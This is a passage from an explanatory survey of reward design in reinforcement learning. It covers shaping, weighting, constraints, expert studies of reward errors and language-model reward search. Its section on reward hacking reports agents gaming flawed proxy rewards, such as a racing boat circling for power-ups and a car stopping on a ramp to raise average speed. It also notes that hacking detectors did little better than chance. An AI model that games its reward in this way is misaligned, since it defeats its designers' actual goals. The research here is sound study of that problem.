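Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy score best in some environment. A designer who uses such a change therefore needs to know something about the environment that rules this out. When writing the code, it is easy to forget to set the potential to zero in final states. Suppose the potential is positive near the target, and the robot falls over there and ends the episode. If the program does not reset the potential to zero, the robot keeps the extra reward from the potential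 and can earn reward by falling over near the target.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how soon the agent will find it, and a bad potential can slow the search. If a cube sits in a box that is open only on the far side, a potential based on straight-line distance rewards the arm for pressing its gripper against the near wall. This can't be the best policy in the long run, but an agent may spend most of its training doing it.

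Ideally, the potential of each state would equal the highest return the agent can get from it. In the corridor, those values are 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 as the agent approaches the goal. With these potentials, every step towards the goal gives a reward of zero, while at the start, standing still gives −0.07 and stepping away from the goal gives −0.14. The agent finds out about each mistake immediately, so it doesn't need to look ahead. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potentials are guesses at them.

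The experiments Klassen recounts from the 1999 paper show what knowledge such a guess requires. In a grid where a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, the potential was minus a rough estimate of the number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another grid, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order before heading for the goal. Distance to the goal would have been misleading there, so the potential counted the flags already collected and estimated what share of the trip remained. A good potential for a robot that folds laundry would require much more knowledge of this kind.

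There are also theoretical reasons not to expect too much of shaping. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) defines a measure of how hard it is to get from one state to another, which is related to how fast an agent can learn, and proves that potential-based shaping changes this measure by at most a factor of two. The result suggests that shaping can't make every hopeless search succeed, but it covers only one measure of difficulty in environments with finitely many states, so it doesn't limit the speed-up a deep network might get on a robot. The classical guarantee for potential-based shaping also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma notes that many current systems update their guidance during training, when the simple version of the theorem no longer applies.

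Few designers seem to use the safe form of shaping. Knox reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, of which 13 used shaping. Eight of those provided enough detail to study closely. None of the eight described which terms defined the task and which were shaping, and none used a recognised safe method. Knox recommends writing the task reward and the shaping as separate functions, and plotting the return with and without shaping during training. If the shaped return rises while the unshaped return stays flat, the agent is learning to collect the shaping rewards. Designers can also fade out the shaping during training, so that the agent finishes on the task reward alone.

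### Setting the weights

Once a reward has several terms, the designer has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. Weights chosen one at a time because each looks about right tend to imply trade-offs the designer would reject if they were spelled out. Shi and Knox propose asking about the trade-offs directly. For example, would a passenger prefer a 30-minute trip for $10 or a 40-minute trip for $5? Choosing the faster trip means that ten minutes are worth more than five dollars, so the weight on a minute must be more than half the weight on a dollar. The next question tests a price per minute in the middle of the remaining range. With two terms, each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

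With more terms, the possible weights form a region instead of a line, and each answer rules out part of it. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms. Because the trips are invented, the program can always choose the most useful comparison. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum and that the answers are reliable. A single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the correct weights.

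A reward function has to rank mixes of outcomes correctly as well as single outcomes, because a policy produces a mix. Knox gives the example of a car that receives a reward of 10 for completing a drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. These rewards put the three outcomes in a sensible order, but a policy that completes nine drives in ten and crashes on the tenth has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, which is higher than the return for staying parked. A designer who would prefer the car to stay parked at that crash rate has to set the crash penalty above 90.

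### Fifteen terms for a walking robot

Rewards written by hand can accumulate many terms, and a widely copied one for four-legged robots has 15. Rudin and colleagues wrote it, and Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) reprint it as a baseline in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. Two terms reward the robot for following a commanded velocity and a commanded turning rate. The other 13 concern style. One of these rewards long footsteps, but most penalise something the robot would otherwise do: bounce, roll and pitch, tilt, strain its motors, jerk its joints, change its commands abruptly, push joints to their limits, hit the ground hard, touch things with parts other than its feet, or fall over.

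Take a single time step in which the robot is walking reasonably well and one knee brushes the ground. These are the terms that are easiest to picture, with invented but plausible measurements:

| Term | Measurement | Formula | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow commanded velocity | off by 0.3 m/s | $1.0 \times e^{-0.3}$ | +0.741 |
| Follow commanded turning rate | off by 0.2 rad/s | $0.5 \times e^{-0.2}$ | +0.409 |
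| Vertical speed | 0.2 m/s | $-2 \times 0.2^2$ | −0.080 |
| Roll and pitch rate | 0.5 rad/s | $-0.05 \times 0.5$ | −0.025 |
| Change in commands | 0.5 | $-0.01 \times 0.5$ | −0.005 |
| Contacts other than feet | 1 | $-1 \times 1$ | −1.000 |
| Sum | | | +0.040 |

Without the knee contact, the sum would be 1.04, so one contact cancels nearly all the reward the robot earned in that step. Perfect tracking gives a reward of 1.5, of which 0.5 is for turning. One contact cancels the part for velocity, and two contacts outweigh the whole tracking reward. If the robot turns exactly as commanded, one contact outweighs the tracking reward only when the robot's velocity is off by more than 0.69 m/s.

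The weights imply other trade-offs that may not have been deliberate. Bouncing at 0.71 m/s carries the same penalty as a knee on the ground. The penalty for falling over is 0.5, half that for one contact, and the main deterrent is that a fall ends the episode and with it the chance of further reward. This deters falling only when walking earns positive reward. A clumsy robot that drags two knees in the example above loses 0.96 per step, so it does better to fall over at once. This can matter early in training, when most robots are clumsy.

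Escontrela and colleagues trained a simulated robot without the 13 style terms, and it learned to move by vibrating its legs at high speed against the ground, exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator. It followed its commands very well, averaging 1.22 m/s at a commanded speed of 1.2 m/s, compared with 1.28 m/s for a robot trained on all 15 terms. But at 0.4 m/s, the slowest speed they tested, it used about nine times as much mechanical energy as the robot trained on all 15 terms, and its motion was too violent to try on a real robot. They then replaced the style terms with a reward learned from a few seconds of dog motion.

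Accurate tracking was therefore an incomplete task metric. The designers also cared about energy, wear and whether the robot survived the walk, and the 13 terms partly measure those outcomes and partly guide how the robot walks. Designers tend to add terms like these in steps 5 and 6, when they train a policy, see it do something odd and add a penalty. Knox reports that 92% of 24 expert practitioners surveyed had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. The method works, but each revision requires a training run, and the reward may end up fitting the particular learning algorithm used to test it.

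### Limits in place of penalties

Some penalties stand in for a limit. The designer of a walking robot has no view on how many units of velocity tracking a knee contact is worth, but may well know how many contacts the robot can tolerate. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state that number directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is the expected total of some cost, such as the number of contacts in an episode, and $d$ is the limit. A common way to solve this is to put the penalty back but let the program set its weight. The agent trains on $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost at each step, and after each batch of episodes the program updates the weight:

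$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\right)$$

Suppose the limit is 2 contacts per episode and the step size $\eta$ is 0.01. The weight rises by 0.1 if the robot averages 12 contacts and falls by 0.01 if it averages 1. The program keeps adjusting the weight until the robot stays within the limit, which is roughly what the designer would have done by hand over several training runs. On rougher ground or with a different robot, the program finds a new weight, but the limit still means 2 contacts per episode.

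The approach has its own difficulties. The weight adjusts to behaviour that is itself changing, so both can oscillate. The limit applies on average, so individual episodes can exceed it, and the robot will usually exceed it while it is still learning. If no policy can meet the limit, the weight grows until the penalty outweighs the task reward. The designer also still has to define the cost. Constraints suit quantities with a natural ceiling, such as motor temperature or contact force. An ordinary penalty makes more sense for energy use, where less is always better.

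### Goals that no reward expresses

Nearly all of the rewards so far are Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Some simple goals do not fit this form. For example, suppose a delivery robot passes two forks in a row, and its owner doesn't mind whether it goes left or right as long as it chooses the same side both times. Let $y_L$ and $y_R$ be the rewards for going left and right at the second fork. If the robot went left at the first fork, going left again must have the higher reward, so $y_L > y_R$. If it went right, $y_R > y_L$. These can't both be true, so no choice of $y_L$ and $y_R$ works.

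The designer can solve this by adding a record of the first choice to the state and giving a reward of 1 for a match. Designers routinely add such information, for example a timer or a list of completed subtasks. The agent needs more training when the goal depends on a long history, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length and the agent sees each one less often.

More memory does not help with goals that concern risk. Suppose a robot has only two gaits, a fast one that damages it on 2% of runs and a careful one that never does, and its owner wants as much speed as possible with damage on at most 1% of runs. The best plan is to use each gait on half of the runs. Whatever the reward, the expected return of this plan is midway between those of the two gaits, so at least one gait scores as well or better. No fixed reward can therefore make the owner's plan the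 single best one, although the owner can express the goal directly as a constraint. The reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be written as an expected sum of rewards, holds only for preferences that satisfy certain consistency conditions, and a hard cap on risk violates one of them.

Knox also points out that the learning system cannot measure some of the outcomes people value, so a hand-written reward formula cannot include them. This simpler limit is a bigger problem for most robot projects than the other two.

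## Finding the errors in a hand-written reward

Most designers look for errors in a reward by training an agent on it and watching the result. Booth, Knox and colleagues ran the survey of 24 practitioners that Knox cites, reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They also asked the practitioners how they judged each version of their latest reward. Eighteen watched the finished agent, 15 plotted a performance metric, and six plotted the return. Seven had caught their agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

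Watching the agent catches errors that show up in its behavior. It can miss a reward that works only with the learner the designer used, or one whose best policy is wrong if the learner hasn't found that policy yet.

### Four numbers in a gridworld

Booth and colleagues looked for both errors in Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water gridworld in which Singh and colleagues had searched for the best reward. The task metric is still the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and the agent cannot eat while thirsty. After it drinks, it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. Booth and colleagues used 200-step episodes.

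A reward for this task is just four numbers:

| State | Literal task metric | Best reward in the original search |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Few people would write the right-hand column by hand, since it gives twice as much reward for being fed while thirsty as for being fed and comfortable. Some of its success also seems to depend on the learner. Singh and colleagues suspected that the literal metric, which uses only zeros and ones, did badly because it has no negative numbers. Their learner started with value estimates close to zero, so negative rewards made every action it had tried look worse than the untried ones and led it to explore.

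Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward's quality depends on the learner. They let each of the four numbers take one of nine values and dropped the rewards that plainly favoured drinking forever, which left 5,196. They trained Q-learning, a simple model-free learner, on each reward ten times per setting, changing only the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the estimates) between settings. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training and compared the rankings. They also compared Q-learning with three widely used deep-learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Training an agent with these takes minutes, so this comparison used only 107 rewards, all written by people.

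| Settings compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

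The correlation is Kendall's, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Ignoring ties, it equals the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.07 therefore means that about 53.5% of pairs are in the same order under both settings, compared with 50% expected by chance.

One reward gave −1 in every state except when the agent was fed and not thirsty, where it gave 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agent was fed for about 47 of the 200 steps in an average episode, compared with about 6 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the literal task metric, which had done so badly in the original experiment.

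Some of the disagreement between rankings is probably noise, because each score averages only ten runs, and 107 rewards are too few to rule out modest correlations between algorithms. But the large differences were real. Booth and colleagues compared the best reward for one setting with the top three from another, testing them all in the first setting with 1,000 new runs for each reward. The first setting's best reward won by a statistically significant margin in 16 of 18 comparisons.

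### Thirty experts with an hour each

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, to solve Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. The first 12 worked on a six-by-six grid and struggled, so the remaining 18 got a four-by-four grid.

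Booth and colleagues judged the submitted rewards by value iteration, which calculates a nearly optimal policy from the known dynamics, rather than by training agents. They checked whether each reward's policy kept the agent fed as well as the policy calculated from the literal metric. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written rewards whose optimal policies did worse at the task. Every available algorithm could learn from the literal metric, so nobody needed to shape the reward, but 97% of participants did.

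Many participants also overfitted, choosing a reward that suited their own learner but did worse with others. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that clearly outperformed their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, a DDQN agent stayed fed for about 28 steps per episode with the rejected reward, compared with 0.2 with the submitted one.

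The 68% is less reliable than the 53%. Participants tried about four rewards each and had three algorithms to test them on, so a few such reversals would happen by chance. The 53% comes from calculating the optimum, so chance in training doesn't affect it.

### Grading states when the learner adds them up

Most of the invalid rewards came from grading states one by one, which participants did in 83% of the sessions. One participant gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, the worst. They thought being free of thirst mattered more than being fed, so they gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty.

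This is a defensible ranking of moments, but the learner adds up rewards over the whole episode. An agent can stand at the water and collect 0.3 at every step by drinking. For simplicity, we ignore discounting and assume that thirst always returns ten steps after the agent leaves the water, which is the average.

If the food is nine steps away, the agent earns 0.3 per step on the way there, 1 for the one step it spends eating, and −1 per step on the way back, when it is thirsty. The round trip earns 2.7 + 1 − 9 = −5.3. Staying at the water for the same 19 steps earns 5.7, so the best policy is never to eat.

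If the food is three steps away, the agent has time to eat for seven steps. The trip earns 0.9 + 7 − 3 = 4.9, and staying put for those 13 steps earns 3.9. The same reward now gives the right behaviour by a small margin, and a designer who tested it in this layout would see nothing wrong.

Changing the 0.3 to 0 would not fix the long trip, which would still earn 1 − 9 = −8 while staying would earn 0, so the penalty for walking home thirsty is also part of the problem. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them said it was a mistake to reward the agent for being hungry but not thirsty, because it would stay at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

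In a four-by-four grid, researchers can calculate the best policy and so prove that a reward is wrong. The experiment shows that trained people write wrong rewards even with only four numbers to set and the task metric written out in front of them. It doesn't show how often robotics teams do the same. Robotics teams might make fewer mistakes, since they have more than an hour, some of the participants had only passed a course, and most teams would notice a robot that never left the water. But a walking reward can have 15 terms, nobody can calculate its optimum, and there is often no agreed metric to compare it with. Booth and colleagues studied no other task, and they point out that their method needs a known metric.

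### Eight checks, applied to self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* provides evidence from published rewards. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks, most of which need no training run, and applied them to the 19 driving papers whose shaping terms the previous section described. They studied ten of the papers in detail, usually by writing to the researchers.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
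|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Preference order | Trips that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving still beats parking | All 9 accepted far too many crashes |
| Loopholes | Odd learned behaviour that the reward encourages | Nothing catastrophic; one car clung to the track centre |
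| Missing outcomes | Things people care about that have no term | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count; collision and repair costs overlap |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the learner does well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount, time step or ending rule | 9 of 10 papers |

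Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a flaw. The last four are warnings.

The preference check takes a few minutes. One reward for the CARLA driving simulator gives one point per metre of progress along the route, with small terms for speed, damage and leaving the lane. Knox and colleagues estimated that a one-kilometre drive scores about 1,003 points, a drive that ends in a crash halfway scores 501, and staying parked scores 0. The reward therefore favours setting off and crashing over staying parked. A flawless driver still scores highest, so the error does no harm if the car learns to drive flawlessly, but it matters for any policy that drives less than flawlessly and for any comparison between a reckless policy and a timid one.

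Two of the nine rewards did rank the crash last, and for these the risk check is more revealing. One was for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. When the car has a clear view, a successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and an attempt times out after 20 seconds, so the returns are:

- getting across: $1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8$
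- crashing halfway: $-10 - 10 \times 0.01 = -10.1$
- never moving: $-100 \times 0.01 = -1$

Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash. Driving and staying put are equally good when

$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1 - p) = -1,$$

which gives $p = 0.83$. The reward therefore prefers driving to waiting even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is a crash every 110 metres.

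The same calculation can also start from an acceptable crash rate and give the penalty it requires. Getting across is worth 1.8 more than never moving, so a designer who would accept one crash in 100,000 crossings needs a collision penalty of roughly 1.8 × 100,000, or 180,000, rather than the published 10.

Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still be judged acceptable. The rewards came from research projects in simulators, one of them a racing game. The estimates depend on assumptions about speeds and distances, but the gaps are so large that better assumptions would hardly change the conclusion.

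Designers do have a good reason to use mild penalties, however, because an untrained agent that loses 180,000 points per crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that this is a learning problem, so designers should change the learning procedure rather than the reward. They can start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

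### Reward hacking

Clark and Amodei (2016) described the best-known example of reward hacking, in which a boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. The boat behaved like the agent in the corridor that stepped forward and back to collect a progress bonus. The learner maximized the reward it was given, but the designers had wrongly assumed that collecting points went together with racing well.

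An anecdote like this doesn't tell a designer when to expect trouble. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They took four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game), fixed a "true" reward for each, and wrote nine flawed substitutes, or proxies, in all. Some proxies gave the right concerns the wrong weights, while others measured a concern by the wrong quantity or in only part of the environment. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

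In one traffic task, the program controls a car on a ramp that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true objective includes short commutes, but the proxy reward uses high average speed instead. Suppose there are ten cars on the highway. If the car on the ramp merges, all eleven slow to 20 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other ten drive at 25 and the average is 22.7, although one car never leaves the ramp. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp because that gave a higher proxy reward.

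In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, with a new kind of behaviour appearing at a certain network size. Longer training, finer control of the car's acceleration and more accurate information about infections also lowered the true reward, each in one task. A reward that looks fine with the current agent may therefore fail when the team switches to a better one, and plotting the trend across smaller agents may give no warning.

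Pan and colleagues wrote the flawed rewards on purpose, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how common such flaws are in practice. They also chose what to count as the true reward. For insulin, they chose the cost of treatment, so the larger network counted as a failure for giving patients more insulin, even though the patients had fewer dangerous blood sugar lows. More capability doesn't always hurt, since in the Atari game larger agents scored better than smaller ones under a proxy that rewarded staying alive without shooting.

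Checking that proxy and true reward rise and fall together is a simple safeguard, but it can miss reward hacking. The two rewards did not move together in the merging task, but elsewhere Pan and colleagues found hacking even where they were clearly positively correlated. The researchers also tried to detect hacking automatically by measuring how far an agent's actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector they describe did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

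Other work has found the same sudden changes. Zhang et al. reported in 2021 that a better optimiser led Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated runner, to earn so much reward from turning cartwheels that it broke the simulator. Learned rewards can be exploited in the same way.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a designer can write a simplified reward, or proxy, that is safe however hard the agent optimises it. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

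In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the designer rewards only the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe even though the kitchen has no term, because losing the kitchen can at most cancel out the gain from one rewarded room.

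Rounding off the values can work too. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, and the equal reward wrongly ranks it below them. A designer can leave out details as long as they don't add up to more than anything the reward does count.

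This no longer holds once the robot can act at random, as most model-free learners do. The safe proxy gave 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. The proxy scores them 1 and 0.9, but the owner would score them 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order. Ignoring the kitchen was safe only because the robot had to clean a room either always or never. Once it can clean a room some of the time, it can always accept a small loss on the proxy that gives the owner a larger gain.

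Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent may use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite order, even though training may never go near those policies. They call this definition conservative, and they show that any finite set of policies allows some useful unhackable proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), start from a reference policy, such as the one a team already uses. They count a proxy as hackable if it correlates with the true reward under that policy but optimising it gives a worse true result than the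 reference policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict definition. It is also closer to what a designer wants to know, whether training on the reward will make things worse than they are now.

### Checks a designer can run

Before a large training run, it can help to shrink the task until a computer can solve it exactly. *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Farsang and Szegletes, 2021) does this for a can-collecting robot with only two states, high battery and low battery. Searching for cans earns 1 per step and recharging earns nothing. In one version, searching on a low battery drains it completely 40% of the time, and someone has to rescue the robot, which then receives a penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot should recharge on a low battery if the penalty is above about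 0.67 and keep searching if it is lower. With a penalty of 0.5, the best policy would be to keep searching and get rescued again and again, even though the penalty looks like a deterrent. The small version can be used to find the penalty at which the best policy changes, although it leaves out most of what makes the real task hard.

Another check is to collect some sample trajectories, rank them by eye, and see whether the reward ranks them the same way. It needs no training on the new reward, only recordings of varied behaviour and a program to add up the return of each. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

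$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ those tied only for the person. The score is again Kendall's correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. Potential-based shaping, a safe way to guide the agent, doesn't affect the score provided the trajectories share the same distribution of starting states.

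In Knox's earlier example, a car's reward favours a gamble with a 10% chance of crashing over staying parked. A person would rank a safe drive first, then staying parked, then the gamble, then a certain crash. The reward agrees with the person on five of the six pairs, so $\sigma = (5 - 1)/6 = 0.67$. The score is fairly high even though the one disagreement is about whether to risk people's lives, because it counts every pair equally. A designer should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

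To test whether the score helps, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories from Hungry Thirsty and asked them to choose the better of two rewards several times, both with and without the score. Participants chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% with the score, and 95% with the score and a plot of the two rankings. They also found the work less demanding with the score. They seemed to finish faster, but the time saving was not statistically significant and did not account for the time it takes to produce a ranking. The expert's ranking came from the task metric itself, so it had none of the mistakes or changes of mind a real expert would bring.

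Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down between two flags. This time the preferences came from a person who had watched pairs of video clips. All participants saw 15 of these pairs and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw the score, updated after every change to the weights.

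Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it. Muslimani and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The 20% average comes from five people and has a standard error of 20 points, which is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never worked. The score also saved little work, as participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

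The choice of trajectories limits what both studies, and any designer who copies them, can find. If all the trajectories show competent landings, the score can't reflect how much reward an agent would get for hovering forever. Muslimani and colleagues recommend recording partly trained agents that learned from different rewards, so that the sample includes several kinds of failure. In Hungry Thirsty, 12 well-chosen trajectories gave nearly the same scores as 1,200, but this may not hold for a task with more ways to go wrong.

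Odd behaviour in a trained policy gives the designer something more specific to test. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory that contains the behaviour, editing it out with as few other changes as possible, and comparing the two returns. If the odd version has the higher return, the error is in the reward.

The last check is to retrain with a second algorithm, or at least a different discount factor, and compare the results on the task metric. The experiments of Booth and colleagues suggest including one or two rejected rewards, since the second-best reward under one learner may be the best under another. Given what Pan and colleagues found, the second learner should be stronger than the first if possible, with a larger network or a longer run. If it earns a high return but does badly on the task metric, it has probably found a flaw in the reward. If it does badly on both, it has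 failed to optimise the reward, which may be fitted too closely to the first algorithm.

Fitting the reward to an algorithm is harmless if the designer knows which part is fitted. This is another reason to keep the task reward separate from the shaping. Booth and colleagues would treat the training reward as a hyperparameter, like the learning rate. A team that changes algorithms can then retune the training reward and still judge the agent by the task reward.

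## Having a language model write and revise the reward

Designing a reward by trial and error mostly means editing a short program, starting a training run and looking at the result. A language model can edit the program, and a script can handle most of the other steps. Researchers call this automated loop reward search, or iterative reward design. It is a practical way to look for $R^*$, the best reward in the first section's formula.

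Automated search for reward functions predates language models. Singh and colleagues tried every reward in their set. In 2010, Niekum, Barto and Spector evolved reward programs by mutating and recombining them, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis tuned a reward by gradient ascent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recounts that searching over free-form programs took many evaluations, while the more structured methods needed a fixed family of rewards or access to the agent's optimisation. A language model can make better first guesses, because it can use the task description and the simulator's code.

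### One round of the loop

The paper records a real run in which a simulated robot arm had to learn to press a button. One round went as follows:

1. **Generate.** The language model read the task description and information about the environment, without the reward that came with it, and wrote eight rewards as Python functions.
2. **Screen.** A script checked that each function ran and returned sensible numbers. All eight passed.
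3. **Train.** The PPO algorithm trained one policy on each reward for a million simulated steps.
4. **Evaluate.** The script measured how often each policy pressed the button. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst 0%.
5. **Select.** The script kept the reward behind the best policy.
6. **Revise.** The language model received that reward's code, with a record of how its terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training, and wrote an improved version.

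The same model wrote all eight rewards from the same instructions, and all eight ran without errors. An engineer who had asked for only one might have got the 89% reward or the 0% reward, and would have found out which only after training. The loop therefore trains a policy on every candidate, which takes a lot of compute.

Some methods try to reject bad rewards before training. CARD keeps recordings of earlier attempts and skips any new reward that fails to score the successes above the failures. This resembles the trajectory ranking that Muslimani and colleagues use to check hand-written rewards. Such checks may catch few bad rewards, though. While developing its own method, one group required each reward to score an expert policy above a random one, and the rule rejected none of roughly 600 candidates.

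### Eureka and Text2Reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for most later work. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a short task description, and had it write 16 reward programs per round for five rounds. Some of the programs crashed, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran.

A success rate of 20% doesn't show which part of a reward needs fixing. Eureka's rewards therefore return each term separately, and the language model gets a log of every term's value throughout training, which Ma and colleagues call a reward reflection. If a term hardly changes, for example, the learner is probably getting no guidance from it, and the model can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues removed the log and supplied only the task score, average performance on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

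Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who had built the tasks on 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83%), which covered ten kinds of robot. The average normalised improvement was 52%. The learner's settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka also had an advantage, because its final reward was the winner of a long search scored on the same metric as the final test, and nobody recorded how many training runs went into the human rewards.

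Eureka can also start from a reward written by a person. On several two-handed tasks, this worked better than starting from nothing, and the search improved on the human reward every time. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. The experts who struggled to set four numbers in Hungry Thirsty fit this explanation.

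*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relies on a person's comments instead of an automatic search to revise the reward. A language model writes a single reward from an instruction and a compact summary of the environment. A script runs the code and returns any error messages to the model until the code works, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on these rewards roughly matched or beat policies trained on expert-written rewards in learning speed and success rate.

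A person can then watch a video of the policy and ask for changes in plain language. An instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down didn't specify which way up, and one sentence of feedback resolved the ambiguity. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%, but only when the first draft of the reward was reasonably good. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, looking only at videos and learning curves, as an ordinary user would.

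### More elaborate searches

In each round, Eureka revises the best reward from the previous round and discards the rest. A discarded reward may contain a useful term, so later methods keep more of these rewards.

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) keeps several separate populations of rewards, called islands. The language model makes a new reward by changing one term of an existing reward or by combining the best terms of two. The new reward joins its island only if its score is at least the island's average. Rewards occasionally move between islands, which keeps the islands from all settling on the same design too early.

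Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the rewards in a tree, with each revision below the reward it came from. To decide which reward to revise next, the program starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}} + v\right).$$

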